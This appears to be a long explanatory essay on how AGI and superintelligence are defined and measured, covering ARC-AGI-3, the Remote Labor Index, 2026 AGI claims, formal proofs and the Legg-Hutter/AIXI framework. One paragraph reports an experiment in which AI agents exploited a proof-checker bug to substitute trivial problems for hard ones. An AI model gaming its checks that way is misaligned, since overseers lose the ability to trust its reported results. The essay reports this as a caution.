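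OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output, by keeping the model's private reasoning between actions and summarising the history. The standard setup discarded that reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of moves and brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the setup discarded its oldest parts too.

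Astra's score depended much more on the harness than on the reasoning setting. At the "low" setting, it scored 17.5% with the standard harness and 98.0% with the Provider Adapter. At "max", the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%. The 99.9% run used the "high" setting and cost about $19,000, compared with about $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, uses the 99.9% figure. ARC Prize now publishes both scores because they measure different things. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. Burnell and colleagues' rule of testing the whole system, including built-in tools, supports using the higher figure. That seems right for judging what Astra can do in practice,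 since discarding a player's reasoning after each move is an unusual handicap. But even the higher score measures learning within one game, so it doesn't show that Astra can still remember a lesson a week later.

With the Provider Adapter, Astra at "max" used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after AI could finish the games. But the comparison counts only experience inside the game, not what the system learned from its training data. The AI researcher Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to consume the entire internet before it can reason well. ARC Prize limits the advantage of such training by building its games from very basic concepts.

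Astra reduced each game to compact notes about objects, positions and rules. In a separate setup that let it run its own code, it wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program for navigation, added rules for combat, then modelled the moving patrols. It used another program to check its predictions against what happened on the screen. The game programs are simulators in the strict sense, since they compute a game's next state from stated rules, but the worlds they simulated were tiny and completely predictable.

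ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI. At the benchmark's launch, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks.

### Doing paid work

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index to test AI on freelance projects that real clients commissioned, in areas such as architecture, video and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the benchmark has 240 projects in 23 fields, representing over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000.

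An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and has to produce the finished work. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered. The main result, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good as the professional's.

The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. By the summer of 2026 the top score was 15.8%, from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

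| Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Best agent at launch, October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 21% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The test setup contributed to the rise, along with better models. For the summer tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent a full desktop computer with over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second AI agent that criticised drafts until the work improved or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run.

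One of the projects required a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. An evaluator could discover this only by opening the 3D file, and automated judges are bad at that kind of checking. An AI judge that the Center calibrated on earlier models estimated GPT-5.5's automation rate at 17.9%, almost three times the rate that human evaluators found. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order.

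The Center for AI Safety found that AI's success rates did not fall as projects took human professionals longer. AI could finish some coding and digital art projects in minutes that would take a person hours, but it failed at transcribing music and at testing a game by playing it, which a skilled person can do quickly.

In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) singles out Fable 5.2's result on the index as a large and important gain that shows it can do previously impossible tasks. The older Opus 5.5 still led slightly on a few other tests in which a judge rates finished work. The research organisation Epoch AI also tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of them, including Fable 5.2 and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

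The projects are self-contained, while most jobs also involve colleagues, changing instructions and responsibility for what happens later, so a rate of 41.3% doesn't mean that AI can do 41.3% of jobs. Fable 5.2 would fall short of the OpenAI Charter's definition of AGI, which requires AI to outperform people at most valuable work, even if these projects represented the whole economy.

### The claims of September 2026

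Astra came out on September 3, 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the release as the start of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, then said that "AGI has arrived."

Neither of them gave a definition or a test, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The Society, which is associated with an academic conference and journal on AGI, therefore compared Astra's published results with a range of tests that researchers had proposed.

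Astra's scores are impressive but uneven. They include 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Many of the older tests had no direct result for Astra. The Society could cite evidence only from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to converse like a person, and for the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something that its designers cannot explain from its design.

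Other proposed tests require an AI to have a body or to spend a long period in ordinary life. In Steve Wozniak's coffee test, a robot has to enter an unfamiliar home and make a cup of coffee. In the Robot Student Test, a robot takes a degree alongside human students. A newer test from Gary Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage has ten very different tasks, and success on eight counts as strong evidence of generality. Marcus cited this test in response to Huang.

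AGI Society also warns against crediting one system with the achievements of another. Days after the claims, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra only formalised and verified it.

Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra lacks a creative spark and does nothing Goertzel couldn't do alone, though it works faster. Under most definitions, an AGI is a machine that can do what people can, so a machine could qualify without exceeding Goertzel's abilities. A stronger objection is that Astra can't do some things Goertzel can, such as accumulate experience over months.

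Brockman's and Huang's claims are true if AGI means a system that can attempt almost any intellectual task and does many of them very well. The evidence doesn't support their claims if AGI means matching a well-educated adult in every domain, or outperforming people at most paid work. Opinion was still unsettled in November, when the business professor Ethan Mollick called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", according to Mowshowitz.

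### Rediscovering general relativity

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test, in which developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. *The Free Press Journal* reported the proposal in October 2026, in *'It's Soon'*. Hassabis uses AGI to mean the full range of human cognitive abilities, including those of the greatest scientists.

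The year is well chosen, because most of what Einstein needed already existed. He published special relativity in 1905, and in 1907 he realised that a person in free fall feels no gravity. Hermann Minkowski had combined space and time into a single geometry, and mathematicians had worked out how to describe curved spaces. Astronomers also knew that Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds (0.012 degrees) a century more than Newton's laws predict. Einstein built on this work and published the final equations of general relativity in November 1915.

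Examiners could check whether the system's theory accounts for the extra 43 arcseconds per century in the precession of Mercury's orbit, and whether it predicts that starlight passing close to the Sun bends by about 1.7 arcseconds. Einstein's 1911 calculation gave half that bending, so a system that only repeated the best physics in its training data would get the wrong answer.

Running the test fairly would be difficult. A single modern footnote in an old book or a hint in the question could reveal the theory. Much less text survives from before 1912 than developers use to train current models, so a failure might reflect too little training data. Failure also would not show that a system is below the ordinary human level, since almost no human physicist could have passed. Success would be much more informative, though it would still be one achievement in one field.

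ARC-AGI-3 involves a similar kind of discovery on a small scale, since the player has to infer the rules of an unfamiliar world. But the player can try a move and watch the result, while Hassabis's system would have only other people's written observations.

Hassabis's 1911 test measures whether a system can discover physical laws, not whether it can run a simulation. A weather program computes the consequences of known equations without discovering new ones. A system could pass the test by writing a few lines of mathematics and calculating two small angles, without simulating anything in detail. Physicists have had Einstein's equations since 1915, but no one simulated two black holes orbiting each other and merging until Frans Pretorius did so in 2005.

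## What counts as superintelligence?

Every common definition of superintelligence requires AI to exceed human ability across a very wide range of tasks, which rules out a chess program however well it plays. The definitions differ mainly in whom the AI has to beat, from individual people in the least demanding to organisations of tens of thousands of experts in the strictest.

### From one person to a whole research field

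The easiest definition to meet is the top row of the Levels of AGI grid, which requires an AI to do better than every human at most cognitive tasks. It sets no minimum margin, so a system that was only slightly better than the best translator, the best accountant and so on would qualify. Good's 1965 definition of an ultraintelligent machine is stricter, because the machine must "far surpass" the cleverest person at all intellectual activities. Taken literally, this excludes a machine that falls short at even one activity, such as writing poetry.

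The best-known definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014): an intellect that "greatly exceeds" human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A system could therefore fall short of humans in a few domains and still qualify. The definition doesn't specify whether human performance means what one person can do or what people can do together. The difference is enormous, since companies design modern airliners that no one could design alone.

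*From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), defines an ASI as a system that exceeds the best that a large, well-coordinated group of people, recruited from the entire human population, could achieve on virtually any task. If one genius working alone would do better on a task than any team, the ASI must outperform that genius.

They also set a concrete bar for ASI. It must reliably outperform groups of tens of thousands of experts who spend ten years on a single problem using only the technology and knowledge available in 2010, and it must do so in at most about a tenth of the time. A group of 20,000 experts would put in 200,000 years of work, and the ASI would have about one year to do better.

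The definition limits the experts to 2010 technology because people become more capable as their tools and textbooks improve. If the experts could use whatever technology existed, the bar would rise every time AI got better. In the extreme case, they could build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem, and then no AI could ever count as far better than people. Ten years with 2010 technology would not be enough to build one. Between 2010 and 2020, the world's AI researchers got only as far as GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT.

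Genewein and colleagues also considered a "human obsolescence" definition, under which an AI is superintelligent if adding a large group of humans makes virtually no difference to its performance. Chess engines probably meet this standard in chess, since a grandmaster who overruled one would usually make its play worse. For general intelligence, the standard could be much higher than the ten-year bar, because people who use AI well might still contribute long after the AI alone had overtaken 20,000 experts. The name is also misleading, because even if people had no thinking left to add, somebody would still have to direct the AI towards results that people want. Genewein and colleagues use the ten-year bar for the rest of their paper.

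A system that performed at expert level in every field, but no higher, would fall between DeepMind's definitions of AGI (roughly the level of a median person) and ASI. DeepMind accepts that such a system would arguably also be a kind of superintelligence.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom also distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A *speed* superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but orders of magnitude faster. At 10,000 times human speed, it could complete a four-year doctorate in about three and a half hours.

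A *collective* superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together vastly outperform any existing person or institution. For example, ten million AI engineers might redesign a continent's electricity network as a single project, each aware of what the others were doing. None would have to be cleverer than an ordinary human engineer.

A *quality* superintelligence thinks at least as fast as a person and is vastly smarter, roughly as people are smarter than chimpanzees. It might have ideas that no human would reach in any amount of time, just as a chimpanzee would not discover calculus in a thousand years. This form is difficult to identify from the outside, because a system that produces an astonishing theorem overnight may have had a deep insight or may have quickly tried a billion routine approaches.

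### Definitions written for policy

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, more than 50,000 people signed it, including five Nobel laureates.

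The call doesn't define superintelligence, but the accompanying paragraph describes it as AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This is close to Good's definition but allows a few exceptions. Like Bostrom's definition, it is ambiguous, because "all humans" could mean each person separately or everyone working together.

News reports defined superintelligence more loosely. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) described it as AI "vastly more capable than humans", which leaves out the range of tasks. In the Future of Life Institute's press release, the actor Stephen Fry said that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that people could neither understand nor control. That prediction may be correct, but the definitions from Good, Bostrom and DeepMind concern only what the AI can do.

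One US bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, does make control part of the definition. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. It defines an "artificial superintelligence" as an AI that can pursue broad objectives autonomously for long periods, match or exceed human cognitive performance in most domains, and potentially change itself in ways that could get round human control. AI that somebody could easily modify to meet these conditions also counts. Since matching human performance is enough, the cognitive part of this definition is closer to most definitions of AGI than to Bostrom's superintelligence, and a machine could be a superintelligence under the bill but only an AGI by DeepMind's definition.

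Vague wording does little harm in a petition, since people can oppose building superintelligence without agreeing exactly what qualifies. Under a ban, a developer would have to know before training a model whether it would qualify, but all of these definitions depend on what the finished system can do.

### A million fast copies of an AGI

Suppose a company builds an AGI that is no better than a median person at most cognitive tasks, then runs a million copies at 1,000 times human speed. In one year, the copies do a billion person-years of thinking. They complete the 200,000 person-years in DeepMind's comparison in less than two hours.

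| Definition | Would the copies qualify? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI | Probably | Whether a group that beats any one person counts as one system |
| Good | Unclear | Some feats may need a rare talent that no copy has |
| Bostrom | Yes | Each copy is already a speed superintelligence |
| DeepMind's ten-year bar | Probably | Whether the copies can divide up most problems |
| Human obsolescence | Doubtful | A gifted human specialist might still improve the result |
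| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Probably | Whether the tasks that need rare talent are few enough to ignore |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Possibly, as might a single copy | Autonomy and the potential to escape control |

DeepMind's definition explicitly allows one ASI to consist of millions of instances, and Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that running human-level AGI on this scale would be a step up to ASI. One reason for doubt is that a large amount of thinking doesn't guarantee a result. Human organisations benefit partly from working in parallel and partly from having members who know different things. Identical copies could also work in parallel, but it is an open question whether they could acquire different knowledge. They could perhaps train for different specialities, since ten years of study would take each of them less than four days. But if the original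 AGI lacked the talent for advanced physics, a million copies might all get stuck on the same problems.

How much a million workers help therefore depends on the kind of problem. They can easily share the work of checking every part of an aircraft design, but coming up with an idea like Einstein's about free fall may be impossible to divide among them.

### Tests with no room at the top

An exam can't distinguish between two candidates who get everything right. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, so a better model could beat it by at most 2.4 points. A test can also fail to measure progress if there is a large gap in difficulty between its questions. In 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. But according to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025),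 the five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, and the sixth was far harder than any AI had solved. The medal therefore revealed little about how much the models had improved.

Marking also becomes difficult. For OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*, a set of attempts at research problems, staff sometimes asked the model to expand a proof after experts had commented, to make its reasoning easier to verify. For some problems, people also picked the best of several attempts. Such results partly reflect human judgement, which is least reliable when the AI knows more than the people judging its work.

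Genewein and colleagues ask whether anyone would recognise an ASI if they were given one. Somebody who used it only for mundane tasks wouldn't. Their own definition is impractical as a test because it would require hiring 20,000 experts for ten years as a control group. They consider designing a practical test for *general* superhuman intelligence an unsolved problem.

Some individual tasks have good measures beyond the human range. Chess engines, for example, can be rated by playing one another. Under the Elo rating system, a player with a 400-point lead should take about 91% of the available points, and one with an 800-point lead about 99%, so ratings remain informative well above the level of the best human players.

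Other tasks have a natural scale, on which the best possible score is a mathematical limit and human performance falls somewhere below it. Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers takes about *n*³ multiplications by the school method. In the late 1960s Volker Strassen found a method that needs only about *n*^2.81, and later researchers got the exponent down to about 2.37. In October 2026 an OpenAI model reduced it to exactly 2.25, a result listed in the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The following month OpenAI proved that no method can have a lower exponent, as Aaronson reported in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026).

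### Hard to solve, easy to check

Problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check are the most useful for recognising superhuman ability. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to make 8,051 takes some trial and error. Anyone can check in a few seconds that 83 × 97 works, even if they couldn't have found the numbers themselves.

Mathematical proofs can have this property too. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, the author writes out every step formally and a computer checks that each one follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. Checking the proof doesn't require understanding why it works or judging whether its idea is clever.

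It can also handle proofs that no person could inspect line by line. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture connected with the distribution of prime numbers. The proof has 17.4 million lines of Lean, according to Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Someone reading one line per second for eight hours a day would need about 600 days to finish it.

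People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, and the checking software has to be sound. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents tried to prove difficult conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Some agents adopted the trick, while others protested and organised a boycott. An AI under pressure to score well may look for flaws in how its work is checked as well as for proofs.

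### OpenAI's results on 372 problems

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 open problems in mathematics. It had tried the model on about 4,000 such problems, according to Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026), so the model made progress on roughly 9% of them. Nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

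The best-known result was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computer science. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for many years, could not read the paper without help from AI. Its central construction was of a completely unfamiliar kind, and Moshkovitz called it "alien craziness" in messages that Aaronson published. The proof came with a Lean version. Aaronson wrote the next day that apparently almost none of the proofs in the release had been understood by anyone yet.

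Human graders could not have reliably checked that paper overnight. With the Lean version, experts could be confident that the conjecture was true before they understood why. Old problems like this one are also a better test than newly written ones, because many capable people have already failed to solve them. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who rushed to publish a milestone result of their own as rumours of the AI proof spread.

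The Xena Project, which promotes formal proof, found Lean code for only about 45% of the papers in the release. Constantin notes that OpenAI warned of possible problems in some of the others, and Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

The release also bears on whether people are becoming obsolete in mathematics. Willison (2026) recounts that in June the mathematician Terence Tao described "big mathematics", in which people would claim the creative parts of a project and AI would do most of the technical work. For OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, released in August, people still prepared the manuscripts, with help from the internal version of Astra that had found the results. By October, people usually contributed only the choice of problem and one prompt. They may still add a good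 deal by deciding which questions matter, but they no longer have to supply the ideas for a proof.

The model solved problems that had defeated whole communities of specialists, in many branches of mathematics at once. No individual mathematician has done anything comparable, so by that standard it was superhuman. It's harder to tell whether it met DeepMind's bar even within mathematics. Nobody knows what 20,000 mathematicians would have achieved if they had all spent ten years on Unique Games, and the model made no reported progress on about 90% of the problems it attempted.

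### Why one field is not enough

Genewein and colleagues exclude AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because each is superhuman in only one domain. Mathematics is much broader than Go, and its methods are useful almost everywhere, but open problems in mathematics are unusually convenient tasks for AI. They are already stated precisely, the AI can work on them without running experiments or dealing with clients, and a computer can often check the answers. Little of this applies to running a hospital. On the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, the best score in November 2026 was 41.3%, well below what a definition based on "virtually all" tasks would require.

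That score is for Claude Fable 5.2. The model behind the October papers is a different one that may be better or worse at ordinary work, but outsiders can't find out while OpenAI keeps it private. The advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted has asked AI companies to stop testing hard problems on private models, although its concern is that the companies will leave the rest of the field behind.

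Aaronson's *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) criticises people who move the goalposts. Twenty years ago, even sceptical computer scientists would have agreed that the time to panic would be when AI solved the Millennium Problems, seven questions with a million-dollar prize for each. Now that it has happened, some of them want to wait for something else. This is a fair criticism of anyone who promised to take AI seriously at that point, but it doesn't mean that superintelligence has arrived. The demand for breadth isn't new, since Good's 1965 definition already included "all the intellectual activities".

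Genewein and colleagues suggest that ASI may also need to create entirely new ways of thinking, as the founders of quantum theory did, and that in its theorems so far AI has mostly explored concepts that humans supplied. Moshkovitz's reaction to the Unique Games proof makes the second claim less certain. If specialists come to see the proof's strange construction as the start of a new theory, it will look more like the invention of a concept than a search among old ones.

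The evidence for superhuman ability will probably remain strongest for some time in mathematics, programming and games, where a computer can check for success. It will be weak in fields such as politics or education, where human judges might take years to discover that an AI's advice was better than their own, or might reject it and never find out. Aaronson hopes that the current upheaval will "merely" be a singularity for the part of the world that deals with hard maths problems.

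## What would the most intelligent possible agent be?

Most definitions of superintelligence compare a machine with people. A mathematical definition can instead describe the best possible performance of any agent, meaning anything that observes and acts. The Legg-Hutter score measures an agent's average success over all computable tasks, and AIXI is the imaginary agent with the highest possible score. Genewein and colleagues place AIXI above ASI, at the top of the scale of intelligence. AIXI chooses its actions by running simulated worlds, so it is the strongest case for the idea that perfect intelligence involves simulating worlds.

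### The Legg-Hutter score

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected psychologists' definitions of human intelligence and condensed them into a single definition, the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then defined each part of that phrase mathematically.

On each turn, the agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number from 0 to 1. The agent always tries to collect as much reward as possible, but what earns a reward differs between environments. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up in a toss of two coins. If the coins are fair, an agent that always guesses one head is right half the time. If they are heavily biased, a good agent notices and switches to guessing none or two.

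The score is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent, or more exactly the rule that picks its next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, and Σ means adding up the results for every computable environment. An environment can involve chance, as long as a program can calculate the probabilities.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. It is never more than 1.
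- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. In this formula, each extra bit of program halves an environment's weight. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The polynomial 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of *k*, but its next value is 58. IQ tests mark 10 as correct, so they reward people for preferring simple rules.

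A specialist such as Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a very low score because it is useless in nearly every environment except chess. A crude program that records which actions have led to reward after each observation would score higher, since it can exploit simple patterns almost anywhere. Legg and Hutter weren't sure how well people would score. Much of the human brain is specialised for signals from human senses, so people might not score very high compared with some learning programs.

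### A small example

Suppose there were only three environments, A, B and C, with shortest programs of 1, 2 and 3 bits. A specialist is perfect in A but scores zero in B and C, while a generalist is mediocre in A and perfect in B and C.

| Environment | K | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.4 |
| B | 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 1 |
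| **Score** | | | **0.5** | **0.575** |

The generalist scores higher, but the length of a program depends on the computer it is written for, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. Suppose that on a different machine A still takes 1 bit, but B takes 3 and C takes 4. The weights of B and C fall to 1/8 and 1/16, and the generalist's score becomes 0.2 + 0.125 + 0.0625 = 0.3875. The specialist still scores 0.5, so it now counts as more intelligent, although neither agent has changed.

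Any universal machine (one that can run every possible program) can imitate any other with a translator program of fixed length, so switching machines changes K by at most the length of the translator. Computer scientists often treat the choice of machine as unimportant for this reason, and it hardly matters when measuring the complexity of a long book. In the Legg-Hutter score, however, each extra bit of K halves an environment's weight, so a 100-bit translator could change that weight by a factor of about 10^30. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the ranking of agents can depend on the machine, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple.

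### How AIXI works

AIXI builds on a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. In this theory, a universal computer runs a program whose bits are chosen by coin flips. Solomonoff's prior for a sequence is the probability that the computer's output will begin with that sequence. Any particular 10-bit program comes up on average once in 1,024 tries, and any particular 20-bit program about once in a million, so sequences that a short program can produce are more probable.

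Solomonoff's method predicts what comes next by discarding every program whose output disagrees with the data so far and averaging the predictions of the rest according to their weights. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) shows that for any sequence a program can generate, such as the digits of pi, the method gives the correct next symbol a probability close to 1 after enough of the sequence has been observed.

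Solomonoff's method only watches. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter extended it to an agent that also acts. AIXI works as follows:

1. Treat every program that could be the environment as a hypothesis.
2. Give each program a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is its length in bits.
3. Discard the programs that would have responded to the agent's past actions with different observations or rewards.
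4. For every possible plan, run each remaining program forward, add up the rewards and multiply by the program's weight. A plan specifies what to do after every possible observation.
5. Take the first action of the plan with the highest total, see what happens, and return to step 3.

For example, suppose an agent has a red button and a blue button, and only three programs are possible. In the first (3 bits), red always gives a reward of 1 and blue gives none. In the second (4 bits), only blue gives a reward. In the third (5 bits), red gives a reward in the first round and only blue does after that. The programs' weights are 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32.

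The agent presses red, because the programs that reward red on the first press have a combined weight of 5/32, compared with 2/32 for blue. If it gets a reward, the agent discards the second program. The first is now four times as probable as the third, so the agent presses red again. If it gets no reward this time, only the third program is left, and it presses blue from then on.

AIXI does this with every possible program, and the programs it runs in step 4 are simulators in the strict sense. If the laws of physics are computable, one of these programs simulates our universe, including the signals that would reach the agent. Others simulate universes with different laws. AIXI plans with all the universes that still fit its observations, so it never has to decide which one is real.

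AIXI can still make fatal mistakes. Legg and Hutter imagine somebody who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. The player wins the note by saying "Yes" and loses it by saying "No". Any intelligent player would say "Yes" by the thirteenth note, but the questioner shoots anyone who says "Yes" to that one. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might survive. AIXI is therefore optimal only on average. Some agents do better in particular environments, but none has a higher expected reward across all of them with these weights.

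### Why no computer can run it

Even a very fast computer couldn't run AIXI. There are infinitely many programs to try, and some run for ever without producing the next observation. Turing proved that no general method can identify all of these programs in advance, so a computer could get stuck in step 3, waiting to find out whether a program fits.

Some uncomputable things can still be approximated by a program that keeps revising its answer until it settles on the right one, even though nobody can tell when it has finished. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that AIXI as normally defined can't be approximated even in this way. One reason is that two actions may be exactly equally good, and confirming an exact tie can take forever. The paper also gives a modified version that can be approximated, if it may choose actions very slightly worse than the best. But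 even a nearly optimal AIXI is not computable in general. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), there is a reference machine for which it would have to solve problems as hard as Turing's halting problem.

Hutter also designed a version that a computer could run in principle, called AIXI*tl*. It considers only programs of at most *l* bits that take at most *t* steps to choose each action. Each program proposes an action and estimates the future reward. AIXI*tl* first searches all proofs up to a certain length and keeps only the programs it can prove never overestimate this reward. In each round, it runs all the remaining programs and takes the action with the highest estimate.

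Choosing each action takes on the order of *t* × 2^*l* operations. With *l* = 100 and *t* = 1,000, this is about 10^33 operations, which would take a computer that performs 10^18 operations per second roughly 40 million years. Each additional bit doubles the time, and 100 bits is only enough for about twelve characters of text.

Searching for proofs of up to *n* bits takes on the order of *n*² × 2^*n* additional steps, though the search happens only once. For proofs of 1,000 bits, that is about 10^307 steps, and realistic proofs would be much longer.

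AIXI*tl* is at least as good, by Hutter's measure, as any program within the same limits whose choices can be justified with a short enough proof. This guarantee doesn't cover programs that act well for reasons nobody can prove, probably including most of today's AI systems.

The original theory deliberately ignores computing time. AIXI makes the best possible use of evidence, but it has unlimited computation to do so. Hutter's example is a message encrypted with RSA, a common method that relies on the difficulty of factoring a large number. AIXI can easily decrypt the message because the public key contains all the necessary information and the time spent factoring doesn't count.

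The score can't be used directly as a practical test, because K is not computable either. Legg and Hutter suggested testing agents on a random sample of environments and replacing K with a measure that also counts a program's running time. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) began investigating whether a test of this kind could work for real agents.

### When AIXI is stupid

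In the toy example, a small change of machine was enough to reverse a ranking. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that the choice of machine can have much worse effects.

For any computable way of behaving, such as always pressing the red button, there is a reference machine on which one of the shortest programs describes a world that looks normal as long as the agent keeps pressing red, but gives it zero reward forever if it presses anything else. AIXI starts out believing strongly in this world. Pressing red never provides evidence against it, because the world looks normal until the agent presses something else. So AIXI keeps pressing red, unless it expects almost no reward from doing so.

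AIXI can do worse than random guessing. Suppose it has to predict a sequence of zeros and ones, and believes it must follow a rule that gets only every third digit right. It would get a third of the digits right, while random guessing would get half.

An AIXI like this can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when measured on a different machine. Leike and Hutter also proved that any computable behaviour, including doing nothing, scores close to the maximum on some machine. They concluded that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

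Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, but ruling out unnatural machines requires a definition of a natural one, and nobody has found a satisfactory definition. Requiring a short translator to some standard machine only moves the problem to the choice of standard. Another remedy is to make the agent explore more, so that it eventually discovers that the dangers it predicted aren't real. One such agent approaches the best possible performance, on average over time, whatever the machine. But it has to try actions that it predicts are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous, and it may fall into a trap that it can't escape.

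The choice of machine affects Solomonoff's predictions much less, because a different machine adds only a limited number of errors. A predictor sees the next digit whatever it guessed, but an agent that never presses the blue button never finds out what the button does. "The most intelligent possible agent" therefore describes a family of agents, with one or more for each machine, and some of them act foolishly by any ordinary standard.

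### Is this what anyone means by intelligence?

Even with a sensible machine, the weights may not match what people care about. Any environment that takes more than 100 bits to describe, which would include running a hospital and almost certainly chess, has a weight of less than 1 in 10^30. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that environments of up to 100 bits almost completely determine an agent's score, although nearly all environments are more complex. This may be an overstatement, since there are so many complex environments that their tiny weights can add up. But an agent could improve enormously at any one complex job, such as medicine, with no visible effect on its score.

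*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to measure intelligence by the quality of decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for weighting the environments. Legg and Hutter need unequal weights of some kind because, according to the "no free lunch" theorems, all methods do equally well on average across all possible problems. With equal weights, a score couldn't distinguish a highly intelligent agent from one that acts at random. This is a good reason to use unequal weights, but it doesn't show that they should be based on simplicity.

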